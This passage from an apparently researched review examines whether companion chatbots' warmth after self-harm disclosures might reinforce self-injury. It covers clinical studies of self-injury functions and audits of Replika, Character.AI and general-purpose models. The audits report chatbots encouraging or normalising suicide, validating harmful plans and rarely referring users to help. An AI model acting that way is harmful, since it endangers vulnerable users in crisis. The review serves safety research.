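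In 2025 Ajmani and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had used AI in a mental health crisis, often because they could not reach a professional or did not want to burden anyone. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Most were already receiving clinical care, and the most common reason respondents gave for using AI was that they did not want to burden others. Believing that one is a burden may contribute to suicidal desire, so it is easy to see the appeal of a listener who cannot be burdened. But someone who confides only in a chatbot cannot find out that a friend would have wanted to know.

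In that survey, people with and without suicidal thoughts in the past year reported benefits. Those with such thoughts also reported relying more on AI and encountering more AI behaviour that facilitated harm. This could mean that chatbots treat people at risk worse, or that people at risk use them more and raise more dangerous subjects. Participants overall ranked honesty above warmth, which suggests that people who want support do not necessarily want as much affection as possible.

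Randomised trials have the comparison groups that these surveys lack, but they address different problems. Zhu and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which chatbots reduced depressive symptoms in young people by a moderate to large amount but had no significant effect on anxiety, stress or well-being. Trials of this kind do not test whether a chatbot responds safely to self-harm.

### A bridge to human care

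Zhu and colleagues argue that some people who would not tell any clinician about self-harm will tell an AI system, and that even an imperfect conversation gives them a point of contact they would not otherwise have.

Experimental evidence supports the first step. Grohol (2026), in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, describes a study by Lucas and colleagues that assigned people to talk to a computer agent or a human interviewer. Those who talked to the computer knew it was a machine and disclosed more sensitive information, including symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress. Grohol calls this lower threshold for disclosure both an asset and a vulnerability.

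Zhu and colleagues' argument depends on the system being a bridge to human care, with explicit ways of helping people reach that care. They consider the case weakest for a chatbot used on its own, which is how people mostly use companion chatbots. The 16 mental health experts whom Ajmani and colleagues interviewed also considered connection with other people essential in a crisis.

Some users do seem to move from the chatbot to other people on their own. Among the students in the Replika survey who did not credit it with preventing a suicide attempt, 23% said it had stimulated their relationships with people and 8% said it had displaced them, while most reported neither. As with the thirty accounts, nobody can say how those relationships would have gone without the app.

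The people who most need a chatbot to connect them with human help may be the least willing to let it. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, people with more serious problems were less likely to want the chatbot to escalate a crisis. A chatbot that insists on human help might drive them away, but if it never mentions human help, they could use it to avoid seeking any.

### Where the two views part

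Both sides can accept that a chatbot should be kind to someone in pain. They disagree mainly about the extra warmth that follows a harmful disclosure, which almost none of the evidence for kindness isolates. Five questions divide the two views:

1. How often do other people's responses keep self-injury going? The reinforcement worry needs this to happen in at least a sizeable minority, while the protective view treats it as uncommon or weak.
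2. Do chatbots actually respond more warmly to harmful disclosures than to other messages? If they mostly switch to stock crisis messages, coldness may be the more urgent problem.
3. What do users do after a warm reply? They might disclose more, injure themselves more or less often, or turn towards or away from other people. More disclosure alone could reflect either reward or trust.
4. Does training for engagement make chatbots more tender towards people who disclose harm, or only more talkative in general?
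5. Can a chatbot stop rewarding harmful disclosures without teaching people to hide them? Those who hold the protective view have reason to doubt it, because hospital staff who tried to avoid "enabling" patients often ended up treating them coldly.

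## How often other people's responses maintain self-injury

The most direct test of whether attention maintains self-injury is to change the attention and see whether the self-injury changes. Researchers have done this many times, but mostly with people who have developmental disabilities. For other people who self-injure, the evidence comes mainly from questionnaires and diaries, which show less about cause and effect.

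### Experiments that changed the response

Lovaas and Simmons (1969) studied three children with severe intellectual disabilities in *Manipulation of self-destruction in three retarded children* (the title uses the language of its time). Self-injury increased when adults responded to it with certain kinds of attention. In another part of the study, the children spent time alone in a room where they were free to hurt themselves, and over successive days they gradually stopped. They may have stopped because they no longer received attention for it, but being alone also removed adults' demands, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

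The researchers also punished self-injury with painful electric shocks. The self-injury stopped at once and came back when the shocks ended. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* notes that Lovaas used shocks for life-threatening self-injury in the 1960s and had stopped by the 1970s.

In a 1977 review of theories of self-injury, the psychologist Edward Carr considered several possible explanations besides attention: escape from unwelcome demands, the sensation that self-injury produces, physical illness, and psychodynamic causes such as guilt. Brian Iwata and colleagues developed the functional analysis, which tests several of these explanations for one person at a time. The researcher runs a series of sessions, often about 15 minutes each, in which self-injury has different consequences. *Understanding Self-Restraint in Neurodevelopmental Conditions* lists the four main conditions as attention,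 demand, alone and play.

In the attention condition, the person has toys or something else to do while an adult sits nearby and pretends to be busy with paperwork. The adult speaks to them only after they self-injure, to express concern. If self-injury is most frequent in this condition, attention is probably reinforcing it. In the demand condition, the adult asks the person to do tasks and lets them take a break whenever they self-injure, so frequent self-injury suggests that escaping the tasks is reinforcing it.

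In the alone condition, the person has no company and nothing to do. Nobody can respond, so self-injury that continues is probably producing its own reinforcement. In the play condition, which serves as a comparison, an adult offers toys and regular friendly attention and makes no demands, so the person has nothing to gain from anyone by self-injuring. The contingency between self-injury and attention is very high in the attention condition and close to zero in the play condition.

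Iwata and colleagues (1994) report the largest collection of these tests in *The functions of self-injurious behavior*. Over 11 years they analysed the self-injury of 152 people with developmental disabilities, in about 4,000 sessions. The results were clear enough to interpret in all but seven cases.

| What maintained the self-injury | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Escape from tasks or other unpleasant situations | 58 | 38.1% |
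| Attention, or access to food or objects | 40 | 26.3% |
| The act itself (automatic reinforcement) | 39 | 25.7% |
| More than one of these | 8 | 5.3% |
| Unclear | 7 | 4.6% |

Other people's responses were the main cause of self-injury in 98 of the 152 cases, or 64%. The most common of these responses was leaving the person alone. Attention, food and objects together accounted for 26% of cases, so attention alone must have accounted for less.

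These experiments are strong because each person serves as their own comparison and the researcher controls what follows the self-injury. A session in which attention comes only after self-injury shows that attention can reinforce the behaviour, but the person's family might respond quite differently at home. The observations by Vollmer and colleagues described earlier suggest how much families vary. In *Direct Observation of the Behaviour of Females with Rett Syndrome*, a study of a genetic condition that severely limits speech and movement, self-injury appeared to be related to adults' attention in four of seven analyses and showed no clear pattern in the other three.

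The bigger limitation is the sample. Iwata and colleagues studied people whom others had referred for assessment or treatment, and some people with developmental disabilities cannot easily ask for company or say that a task is too hard. If self-injury is one of the few signals that carers reliably notice, their responses are unusually likely to reinforce it. A teenager who can send a message has other ways to get a response, though they may not work.

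A functional analysis also works only if self-injury happens often enough to compare one 15-minute session with another, but non-suicidal self-injury in the general population tends to happen a few times a week or less, usually in private. Nor could researchers ethically offer a distressed student sympathy only after an injury. The experiments show that social reinforcement of self-injury occurs, but the 64% figure doesn't apply to people without developmental disabilities.

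### The reasons people give

When adolescents and adults can describe why they injure themselves, researchers usually ask them. In the 2004 study that introduced the four-function model, Nock and Prinstein gave 89 adolescent patients a list of 22 reasons for self-injury and asked how often each applied. Many studies have since used the same list or a similar one.

*Functions of nonsuicidal self-injury in a Hungarian community adolescent sample* (Reinhardt, Kökönyei and colleagues, 2021) summarises a 2018 meta-analysis of 53 samples by Taylor and colleagues. According to this summary, between 66% and 81% of people reported reasons to do with their own internal state, most often escape from an unwanted feeling. Between 32% and 56% reported social reasons. The most common social reason was to communicate distress, and the least common was to punish or hurt someone else.

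Most people give several reasons, so these groups overlap heavily. *Non-suicidal self-injury function* reports that 85% of 1,101 Chinese adolescents with depression injured themselves to stop bad feelings. About 52% wanted to avoid doing something unpleasant, 46% wanted others to know how desperate they were, and 38% wanted attention. More than half gave at least one reason of each of three types (internal relief or sensation, escape from other people's demands, and a response from others), while only 15% gave internal reasons alone. On average, the adolescents endorsed internal reasons more than twice as strongly as either of the other two types.

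Of the boys, 49% said they wanted attention, compared with 36% of the girls. This also fits poorly with the stereotype of a girl who self-injures for attention.

People may give a social reason for self-injury that has little to do with how often they do it. In *The prevalence of Nonsuicidal Self-Injury (NSSI) in a representative sample*, Plener, Allroggen and colleagues (2016) surveyed 2,509 people in Germany aged 14 and over, 78 of whom had injured themselves at some point. Those 78 rated four functions of self-injury from 0 to 4, with one question for each. The two automatic functions, getting rid of negative feelings and feeling something, averaged 2.25 and 1.79, while the two social functions averaged 1.64 each. People who rated the automatic functions higher had injured themselves more often over their lives, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.26, but ratings of the social functions were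 not associated with frequency.

This is weak evidence against the idea that social reinforcement drives most repeated self-injury. With 78 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.22 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so the study could easily have missed a modest association. Many participants were recalling self-injury from years earlier, and a single question covered both communicating with others and getting attention, which are different aims.

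The Chinese study had over ten times as many people with a history of self-injury and found much the same result. Once the researchers corrected for the number of tests, only internal reasons predicted how often the adolescents had injured themselves in the past year. But *Untangling the Impact of Social Context on Non-suicidal Self-injury* (Turner, 2015) cites earlier research that linked social reasons to more frequent and more severe self-injury.

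Frequency is also a flawed measure of a reinforcer's strength. Relief from distress may last an hour or two, so someone who relies on it may injure themselves again the same week. A single injury that a parent discovers could lead to a month of gentler treatment, so the parent's response could be a powerful reinforcer even for someone who rarely self-injures.

### What self-reports can miss

Turner gives two reasons why questionnaires may underestimate social reinforcement. The first is that people may be ashamed to say they wanted a response, and leave that reason out because they know others may call them manipulative or needy. Turner cites a study in which adolescents tended not to give social reasons for their own self-injury but rated them as the most common reasons for other people's. The adolescents may have been hiding their own reasons, and they may also have picked up the same stereotype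 as the emergency department staff in the previous section and assumed that everyone else wanted attention.

The second reason is that people often don't notice what is reinforcing their behaviour, so no rewording of the question would reveal it.

Questionnaires can also overestimate social reinforcement, because some people hope for a response that never comes. The meta-analysis therefore shows how many people hope for or recognise a social effect, but the number who would self-injure less often without that effect could be higher or lower.

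### Four functions or two

Researchers have also used the same questionnaires to debate whether self-injury has four functions or two. They use factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of answers that tend to go together. If people who self-injure to get attention are usually the same people who do it to escape demands, the analysis will tend to combine the two reasons into a single social factor.

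In *The functions of nonsuicidal self-injury*, Klonsky and colleagues point out that two factors fitted Nock and Prinstein's original data as well as four did. Nock and Prinstein kept four to match their theory. Their two social factors correlated at 0.78, high enough to suggest they measured the same thing, and one of the automatic factors had only two questions.

Klonsky and colleagues then analysed answers to two questionnaires from 1,157 patients in treatment for self-injury. They didn't specify in advance how many groups, or factors, the answers should form. Answers to the first questionnaire, which 946 of the patients completed, clearly formed two factors, one internal and one social. For the second, the researchers also considered three factors but preferred two because the third was hard to interpret.

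Reinhardt and colleagues also found two factors among 418 Hungarian adolescents, but the pattern differed between girls and boys. In *Assessing the Functions of Non-Suicidal Self-Injury*, Izadi-Mazidi, Yaghubi and colleagues (2019) compared the rival models in 178 Iranian students who had injured themselves in the past year. The four-factor model fitted best, though it fell slightly short of one of the researchers' own standards for an acceptable fit. In *Beyond distress relief*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) still treat the four-function model as the field's standard, but argue that clinicians have concentrated too much on relief from distress. They say that 29% to 47% of adolescents in clinical samples self-injure to generate a feeling.

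Klonsky and colleagues have the better evidence about how people's answers group together, but factor analysis can't show how many kinds of reinforcement there are. People who go to the pub for company may also be the ones who go to avoid housework. Their two reasons would be correlated, but if their friends stopped coming, they would still have a reason to go. Iwata and colleagues could separate attention from escape because they changed one at a time, and most of the people they tested responded mainly to one kind of consequence.

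Two functions are enough for counting how many people's self-injury has a social side, but the distinction between attention and escape is useful when deciding how to respond to a particular person. Less pressure might help someone who injures themselves when others press them too hard, while extra affection might make no difference.

### Diaries of self-injury and support

Diaries avoid some of the problems with questionnaires, because participants don't have to know whether self-injury affects their relationships. They report the self-injury and the support separately, and the researcher looks for a connection.

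Turner recruited 60 adults in the Vancouver area, aged 18 to 35, for a 14-day diary study. All had injured themselves at least ten times in their lives and at least once in the past year. Their average age was 23, and 85% were women. Turner, Cobb, Gratz and Chapman published the findings in a journal in 2016.

Each evening, participants filled in an online questionnaire that divided the day into morning, afternoon and evening. For each part of the day, they rated their urges to self-injure and the support they had received from partners, parents and friends. They rated support on 12 pairs of adjectives covering practical help, reassurance and sensitivity. They also went through a list of 17 kinds of unpleasant interaction, such as someone losing their temper. If they had injured themselves that day, they said whether anyone knew. Participants completed 735 of the 840 possible entries, and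 31 participants reported self-injury, on 90 days in total.

To find out whether support increased after self-injury, Turner used a statistical model that, leaving out a term for the passage of time, amounts to

support tomorrow = a + b × support today + c × self-injury today

Here *b* accounts for the likelihood that people with supportive partners today will have supportive partners tomorrow. The figure of interest is *c*, the change in support that follows self-injury beyond what today's support would predict. Participants felt more supported the day after self-injury only when another person knew about it.

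Social reinforcement would require that contrast. The contrast also makes it less likely that people simply felt better after self-injury and saw their friends as kinder, because support would then probably have risen after secret self-injury too. However, people may choose to reveal self-injury on days when they expect a kind response.

But the result depends on very few cases. Others knew about only 27 of the 90 acts, and those 27 came from 10 participants. A romantic partner knew about 25 of them. Someone was present in 14 cases, always a partner, and in eight the participant told someone. A couple of unusually attentive partners could have strongly influenced the finding. It is also little evidence of how parents or friends respond, and even less of how a chatbot would.

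Turner's measure of support may miss part of the effect, because participants rated only people they had been in contact with that day. If a partner came over only because of the self-injury, the score would reflect how kind the partner was during the visit, but not that the self-injury had prompted it.

For support to reinforce self-injury, it must increase after self-injury and also make self-injury more frequent. On days when participants felt well supported, particularly by a partner, they had weaker urges and were less likely to injure themselves. But their urges were stronger the day after they had more support than usual. This next-day increase looks like reinforcement, and is probably the study's most suggestive finding for anyone worried about chatbots.

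There are at least two other explanations. One is that being helped may leave people feeling less capable. Turner cites earlier diary research, not about self-injury, in which people who received support felt worse the next day. The other is that the support may have come on the worst days, and bad days tend to follow one another.

A hypothetical case shows how much this second explanation could account for. Suppose that one day in five is a bad day, and that a partner gives extra support on 80% of bad days and 30% of ordinary days. The support has no effect on urges, and strong urges follow 50% of bad days and 10% of ordinary days whether or not the partner gives it. Strong urges would still follow 26% of the days with extra support and 13% of the days without it, so anyone who looked only at support and urges would think that the support had doubled the risk.

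Turner's models adjusted for the previous day's urges, which removes only some of this distortion because days with equal urges can differ in other ways. The next-day result also covers support of every kind. Most of that support came on days when nobody had discovered any self-injury, so the result can't show what happens after people receive support because they injured themselves.

### When more support goes with less self-injury

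Other studies find that people who feel better supported injure themselves less. In *A cross-sectional matched sample study of nonsuicidal self-injury among young adults*, young adults who currently self-injured reported less support from family, friends and partners than those who had never self-injured. This comparison can't show whether poor support led to self-injury or self-injury strained the relationships.

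Kellerman, Millner and colleagues (2022), in *Social Support and Nonsuicidal Self-injury among adolescent Psychiatric Inpatients*, compared days when the same person felt more or less supported. They asked 118 adolescents on a psychiatric ward to rate the support they had felt since the last check-in, usually a day earlier, and to say whether they had hurt themselves. For each extra point of support on a ten-point scale, the odds of self-injury were 28% lower if the support came from staff and 22% lower if it came from family. Support from friends and other patients made no clear difference.

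Both answers covered the same period, so the support may have prevented self-injury, or staff may have seemed less supportive to someone who had just hurt themselves. Either way, the finding doesn't contradict social reinforcement. Support can make self-injury less likely on the day it is given and still reward self-injury if the support comes mainly afterwards. Whether it does depends on whether the person would have received the same support without the injury, a principle that clinicians have built into treatment.

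Over longer periods, revealing self-injury doesn't seem to bring lasting support from everyone. *What happens when you tell someone you self-injure?* surveyed adolescents three times, one year apart. Support from the people closest to them outside the family tended to fall over time among those who told someone, but rose among those who told nobody. Family support increased at first in both groups. Turner also cites a study in which adolescents who self-injured grew closer to their fathers over a year, while those who took other kinds of risks did not.

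These results can fit with the diaries. A partner might be especially kind the day after an injury but worn out by the tenth injury. The kindness could reinforce self-injury within a day, while the relationship slowly deteriorated and left the person with fewer other sources of comfort.

### Responses to pictures of self-injury online

Social media makes other people's responses easier to count. In 2018 Rebecca Brown, Plener and colleagues published a study of about 2,800 Instagram pictures of self-inflicted wounds. Pictures of more severe wounds received more comments. Most comments were neutral or sympathetic, some offered help, and few were hostile.

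This is direct evidence that strangers can give more attention to more serious injuries without wishing anyone harm. It supports the first part of the argument about escalation, that worse harm brings a bigger response. The second part is that people who receive more comments go on to injure themselves more often or more severely, or at least post worse pictures. Counting comments on existing pictures can't show that. It's also possible that people with severe injuries received more comments because they had more followers or belonged to groups whose members comment on everything.

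Researchers could test the second part by following the same accounts over time. If comments are reinforcing, a person who receives unusually many should post again sooner than they otherwise would. But posting sooner might mean that the comments rewarded posting rather than self-injury, because someone can post an old picture, just as a chatbot user can describe an old injury.

### Who is likely to be affected

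No equivalent of the 1994 series exists for people without developmental disabilities, so any estimate is rough. Between a third and just over half of people who self-injure report a social reason, but for most of them relief matters more. In earlier research cited by Turner, 14% to 30% said nobody knew about their self-injury, so other people's responses can hardly be maintaining it in that group. Of the 31 people who injured themselves during the two weeks of diaries, only 10 did so with anyone else's knowledge.

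Other people's responses may well help to maintain self-injury in a sizeable minority of those who self-injure, usually alongside relief from distress. They are probably the main cause for far fewer. Social reinforcement therefore seems common enough to worry about, but the evidence doesn't support the idea that most people who self-injure would stop if others paid less attention.

Social reinforcement seems most plausible when someone close to the person quickly discovers the injuries, or when the person gets little response to anything milder. Turner notes that people who report social reasons for self-injury also tend to be lonelier and to have been bullied more. Loneliness could make a kind reply more rewarding, but it could also result from the self-injury.

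These proportions may not carry over to chatbots. Other people didn't know about 70% of the acts in Turner's diaries, so they couldn't respond to them. Someone who hides self-injury from friends and family might tell a chatbot about it within minutes. If a chatbot's sympathy works as a social reinforcer, it could affect people whose self-injury no one has ever responded to.

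## How companion chatbots respond when users disclose harm

To find out whether a chatbot responds more warmly when users disclose harm, researchers need to compare its replies to those disclosures with its replies to other messages. Several studies have looked closely at the replies to disclosures. The one that comes closest to this comparison covers distress in general, not self-harm specifically.

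### Five kinds of message and seven kinds of reply

In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 47,000 messages between users and three chatbots. The data included 98 Character.AI conversations and 47 Replika conversations donated by users. The researchers excluded stories in which the user wrote as a fictional character, and exchanges that went little further than a greeting. A few very long conversations supply most of the Replika data, where the mean length was 564 messages and the median was 30.

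Another 386 conversations came from an experiment in which 110 people talked to GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, once a week for four weeks. The chatbot remembered earlier sessions but had minimal instructions, so its replies show how the model responds by default, not how a companion product would respond.

The researchers sorted users' messages into five types, which they call states. Two are distress with an outside cause, such as a bereavement or a bad boss, and distress from within, such as hopelessness or guilt. The others are requests for help with a personal problem, statements of a significant belief, and everything else. Two-thirds of the messages were in that last, ordinary group. The researchers counted suicidal thoughts as distress from within and didn't separate them from everyday sadness.

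Replies fall into seven types:

- pushback, setting a boundary or referring the user to outside help
- caring, such as telling the user that the chatbot is there for them
- practical advice
- follow-up questions
- validation of the user's feelings
- agreement with a belief
- everything else, including small talk and replies that miss the point

Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, labelled the messages. On a sample of them, its labels matched those of two of the researchers about as well as the two researchers' labels matched each other.

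### Working backwards from replies to a policy

A chatbot's response policy is the probability of each type of reply after each type of message. Chu and colleagues estimated it with inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers start with observed behaviour and look for rewards that would explain it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer chooses the rewards and a program learns behaviour that earns them.

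Chu and colleagues first counted how often each type of reply led to each type of user message next. For example, they counted how often a distressed user who got advice was still distressed one message later. They then searched for 35 rewards, one for each pairing of message and reply, that would lead a chatbot with an eye on the rest of the conversation to reply as the real one did. This gives each pairing a value, Q, which combines its immediate reward with the value of what tends to follow. The policy is

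P(reply | message) = exp(Q for that reply) ÷ the sum of exp(Q) for all seven replies

A reply whose Q is 1 higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as likely.

The rewards are fitted to a chatbot's behavior and don't show what its developer trained it to do. For common types of message, these estimates predicted unseen replies about as well as simple counts did, so they are close to ordinary frequencies. The method helps mainly with rare types, where the counts are too small to be reliable.

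### Warmth after distress and after ordinary messages

When users' distress came from within, GPT-4.1 gave practical advice 25 percentage points more often than Character.AI and 30 points more often than Replika. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no typical reply, perhaps because the sample mixes 112 characters. It validated users' feelings 11 points more often than GPT-4.1, but it also gave more replies that didn't address the distress.

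Chu and colleagues' comparisons between platforms also show how far the contingency between distress and warmth differs from one platform to the next, although they did not set out to measure this. Here, warmth means caring and validation together, and ordinary messages are the baseline. The table adds up their differences in caring and validation, in percentage points.

| Extra warmth compared with GPT-4.1 | After distress from within | After distress with an outside cause | After ordinary messages |
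|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | +13 | −1 | −10 |
| Replika | +9 | −1 | −8 |

Character.AI was 13 points warmer than GPT-4.1 towards distress from within and 10 points cooler in ordinary chat, so its contingency (how much warmer it was towards distress than in ordinary chat) was 23 points higher. Replika's contingency was 17 points higher than GPT-4.1's. For distress with an outside cause, the gaps were smaller, at 9 points for Character.AI and 7 for Replika. If follow-up questions also count as attention, Replika's lead over GPT-4.1 after distress from within grows to 33 points, while Character.AI's hardly changes.

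This is the best available hint that companion apps' warmth depends more on distress than a general-purpose model's does, but it is only a hint. The sums compare platforms and don't measure how much warmth depends on distress within any one of them, and chance could explain seven of the twelve differences behind the table.

The labelling rules could also make Replika's contingency look too large. They put affectionate role-play, such as cuddling, in the "everything else" group if the user wasn't really distressed. Role-play made up 66% of Replika's replies in that group and 3% of GPT-4.1's, so Replika may have been much more affectionate in ordinary chat than the table suggests. Another rule has the opposite effect for the most serious messages, because it counted any reply that suggested a crisis line or a professional as a referral, however tender the rest of it was.

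Warmth may also depend more on the whole conversation than on the latest message. GPT-4.1 gave caring replies to ordinary messages 16 percentage points more often in conversations about emotional support than in casual chats, one of the few group comparisons to pass the researchers' strictest statistical test. If this difference reflects how the chatbot works, a lonely user who brings up something painful could get kinder replies for the rest of the conversation, even on unrelated topics. Comparing replies from one message to the next would miss most of that benefit.

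The link between expressing distress and receiving validation may be stronger for some users than for others. Character.AI validated feelings 22 percentage points more often after distress with an outside cause when the user had a strong bond with the chatbot. Chu and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because the groups were small.

### Four weeks with GPT-4.1

Reinforcement would be a greater concern if a chatbot responded more warmly to distress the longer someone used it. GPT-4.1 shows little sign of this. Caring and validation together rose by about 2.4 percentage points a week after messages expressing distress from within, compared with 0.9 points after ordinary messages. The gap would therefore widen by roughly 1.4 points a week, but none of the trends behind these figures is statistically distinguishable from no change.

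The clearer change was in follow-up questions, whose estimated probability fell by 8.3 points a week after distress from within and by 6.5 points after distress with an outside cause. Replies with pushback, boundaries or referrals became more common after distress from within, rising by 3.7 points a week. Between the first and last weeks, boundary-setting accounted for 55% of the growth in these replies and referrals for 37%, so very little of it was disagreement with the user.

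The users didn't seem to be causing the change, since they sent much the same mix of messages each week. A simpler analysis of the raw replies also showed the fall in questions after distress with an outside cause. After distress from within, it showed a smaller fall that could be due to chance.

Chu and colleagues see the loss of questions as a safety problem, because questions can help people work through a difficulty instead of dwelling on it. But the change is mildly reassuring about reinforcement, because follow-up questions are a form of attention. GPT-4.1's questions fell by only about one point per week after ordinary messages, less than after distress, so any advantage distress had in drawing questions was shrinking. However, four sessions with a general-purpose model are a poor guide to months with a companion app, and the study did not test Character.AI or Replika over repeated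 sessions.

### Simulated users in a suicidal crisis

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots respond to suicidal users. A language model played six people, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, who were either thinking about suicide or planning it. Each conversation lasted 20 turns, and the chatbots tested were Replika, three Character.AI characters (a best friend, a therapist and a "bully cheerleader") and four general-purpose models. Another model, GPT-5.4, checked every reply in the 960 conversations for nine harmful and seven protective behaviours.

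In 170 of the 240 companion-app conversations about planning (71%), the chatbot at least once glorified or normalised suicide, encouraged the user towards it, or gave information about methods. Among the general-purpose models, Grok 4.3 produced five or more instances of harmful behaviour in 83% of its conversations, in the same range as the companion apps, compared with 17% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. The makers of these general-purpose models have all since released newer models or versions, and companion apps also change without notice.

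The two views disagree on whether chatbots mostly respond to disclosures of harm with stock crisis messages. These companion apps offered crisis resources or a referral in only 5% of conversations about suicidal thoughts and 18% of those about planning, while the general-purpose models did so in 83% and 97%.

The study can show whether the companion apps responded more warmly to planning than to suicidal thoughts. It has no ordinary conversations for comparison, so it leaves open whether suicidal users got more warmth than other users.

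| Companion apps: average instances per conversation | Suicidal thoughts | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Listening without judgement | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| Validating harmful beliefs | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Glorifying or normalising suicide | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Shaming the user | 1.4 | 0.3 |

At the more serious stage, sympathetic listening became slightly less common, approval became more common, and shaming almost disappeared. A user who wanted acceptance would have received more of it after a more serious disclosure, though in a dangerous form.

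Most of the drop in shaming came from the bully character, which shamed users 4.6 times per conversation at the earlier stage and 1.2 times at the later one. If a character like this shamed a real user less whenever they described something worse, the relief could act as negative reinforcement. But the two stages were separate conversations, so no simulated user experienced the change. Liao and colleagues also warn that the judge may react differently to more explicit messages.

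### Replika's replies to self-harm

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, by Juneja and Lomidze (2026), gives a much milder picture of how Replika handles self-harm. They simulated nine users, most of whom had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder or an eating disorder. Each simulated user exchanged 40 everyday messages with Replika to give the app some history to draw on, then went through a series of risky scenarios.

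When the users with depression described self-harm as a way of coping, 6.2% of Replika's replies were harmful. The figure was the same for passive thoughts of suicide and zero for active ones. These percentages are consistent with about 32 replies per scenario, so 6.2% probably means two replies. Replika did far worse on eating disorders, where 44% to 63% of replies were harmful, depending on the scenario. In a repeat of the whole test on Character.AI, 36% of replies across all scenarios were harmful.

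Replika supported or mirrored the user in 91% of its replies, so how often it did so could not have depended much on what the user disclosed. Roughly half of the simulated users' messages expressed a risk, hostility or a harmful belief. Even if every one of those messages had drawn a supportive reply, about 82% of the other messages would have drawn one too, and the contingency (the difference between the two rates) could be no higher than about 0.18. However, this calculation counts only whether a reply was supportive, so it would miss a difference between mild and intense support.

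Constant support can also be dangerous. When a simulated user said they intended to do something risky, 72% of Replika's supportive replies were harmful, because the app tended to support the plan as well as the person. A chatbot can therefore be unsafe even if its warmth hardly depends on whether users disclose harm.

### Real conversations

Simulated users may not write or react as people do. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Most of the chats were with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that these users often treated as a friend or partner.

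The researchers found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10%. A case could involve more than one of these responses.

For some behaviours, Moore and colleagues compared the chance of a certain type of reply after a particular kind of message with the usual chance of that reply. The chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest in the three messages after a user had done so. This is much like measuring a contingency in which the user's behaviour and the chatbot's response are both expressions of affection.

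The same method could show whether chatbots respond to suicidal disclosures with more warmth than usual, but it would need a different measure of warmth. A chatbot rarely has reason to acknowledge the feelings behind self-harm unless the user has mentioned self-harm, so the usual rate of that reply will be close to zero. Expressions of closeness or affection would be a better measure because they can follow any message.

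In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots match their users' emotions. They extracted more than 30,000 conversations from screenshots posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023, when chatbots were much less advanced. Software scored each message for eight emotions. When a user's message first scored highly for an emotion, the chatbot's reply scored above the chatbots' average for that emotion. This happened with sadness and anger as well as joy and love.

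Matching a user's emotion is different from offering comfort, since a sad reply to a sad message could seem sympathetic or merely gloomy. The match was also about twice as strong for joy as for sadness, which gives little reason to think that the chatbots' most emotional replies went to users in pain. To test whether chatbots reward sadness, researchers would need to know whether the replies became more loving after the user became sad.

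Chatbots played along with roughly 60% to 70% of users' sexual or violent messages. But when users brought up self-harm, about 12% of replies were polite refusals and 27% were incoherent or gave no real answer, both higher than for other topics. Disclosing self-harm may therefore have brought these users less engagement than usual, which would be a negative contingency. The classification is rough, because the model that sorted the replies was right only 61% of the time when people checked it.

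### Why the rates of harm differ so much

The headline figures for harmful replies to disclosures range from zero to 71%, but they measure different things.

| Study | Who wrote the users' messages | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | A model playing people who were planning suicide | Conversations with at least one of three dangerous behaviours | 71% |
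| Juneja and Lomidze | A model playing people with depression | Harmful replies in scenarios about self-harm or suicide | 0% to 6.2% |
| Moore and colleagues | Real users who reported harm from chatbots | Disclosures after which the chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm | 10% |

Counting conversations instead of replies makes an enormous difference. If each of 20 replies independently had a 6.2% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply would be

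1 − (1 − 0.062)²⁰ ≈ 0.72

This is almost exactly the rate that Liao and colleagues found. The match is a coincidence, because harmful replies probably come in clusters, but it shows that similar behaviour can produce figures of 6% and 71%.

The unit of measurement doesn't account for the whole gap. In Liao and colleagues' conversations about planning, Replika averaged 4.4 instances of the three dangerous behaviours per conversation, or about one for every five replies. Juneja and Lomidze found no harmful replies to active suicidal thoughts. The scripts probably matter, because a simulated user who keeps adding to a plan for 20 turns gives a chatbot many more chances to say something dangerous than one who describes self-harm as a way of coping. The two teams may also have tested different versions of Replika, and they used different models as judges.

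Definitions of harm vary too. The 71% figure covers only the three most dangerous behaviours, but Liao and colleagues' full list also includes replacing professional care and displacing human relationships. Under that list, inviting a suicidal user to come back and talk at any hour can count as harmful, though other researchers might consider it kind.

The results of studies that use real conversations depend on who shares their chats. Moore and colleagues looked for people who had come to harm, and excluded logs with no sign of delusions. Reddit users tend to post funny or shocking screenshots, and people who donate their chats can leave out embarrassing ones. These studies can't be used to estimate how often companion chatbots respond dangerously when users in general disclose self-harm.

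### A paired test of extra warmth

A chatbot could do well in all of these audits and still reward harmful disclosures. The chatbot in the earlier example, which writes three warm sentences after an ordinary message and ten after a disclosure, might also discourage self-harm every time and give a helpline number. An auditor using Liao and colleagues' list could then find several protective behaviours and nothing harmful, and Juneja and Lomidze's method would probably class the reply as supportive and harmless. The reply may well be right for that moment, but an auditor who reads only the reply about self-harm can't see that it is longer than usual.

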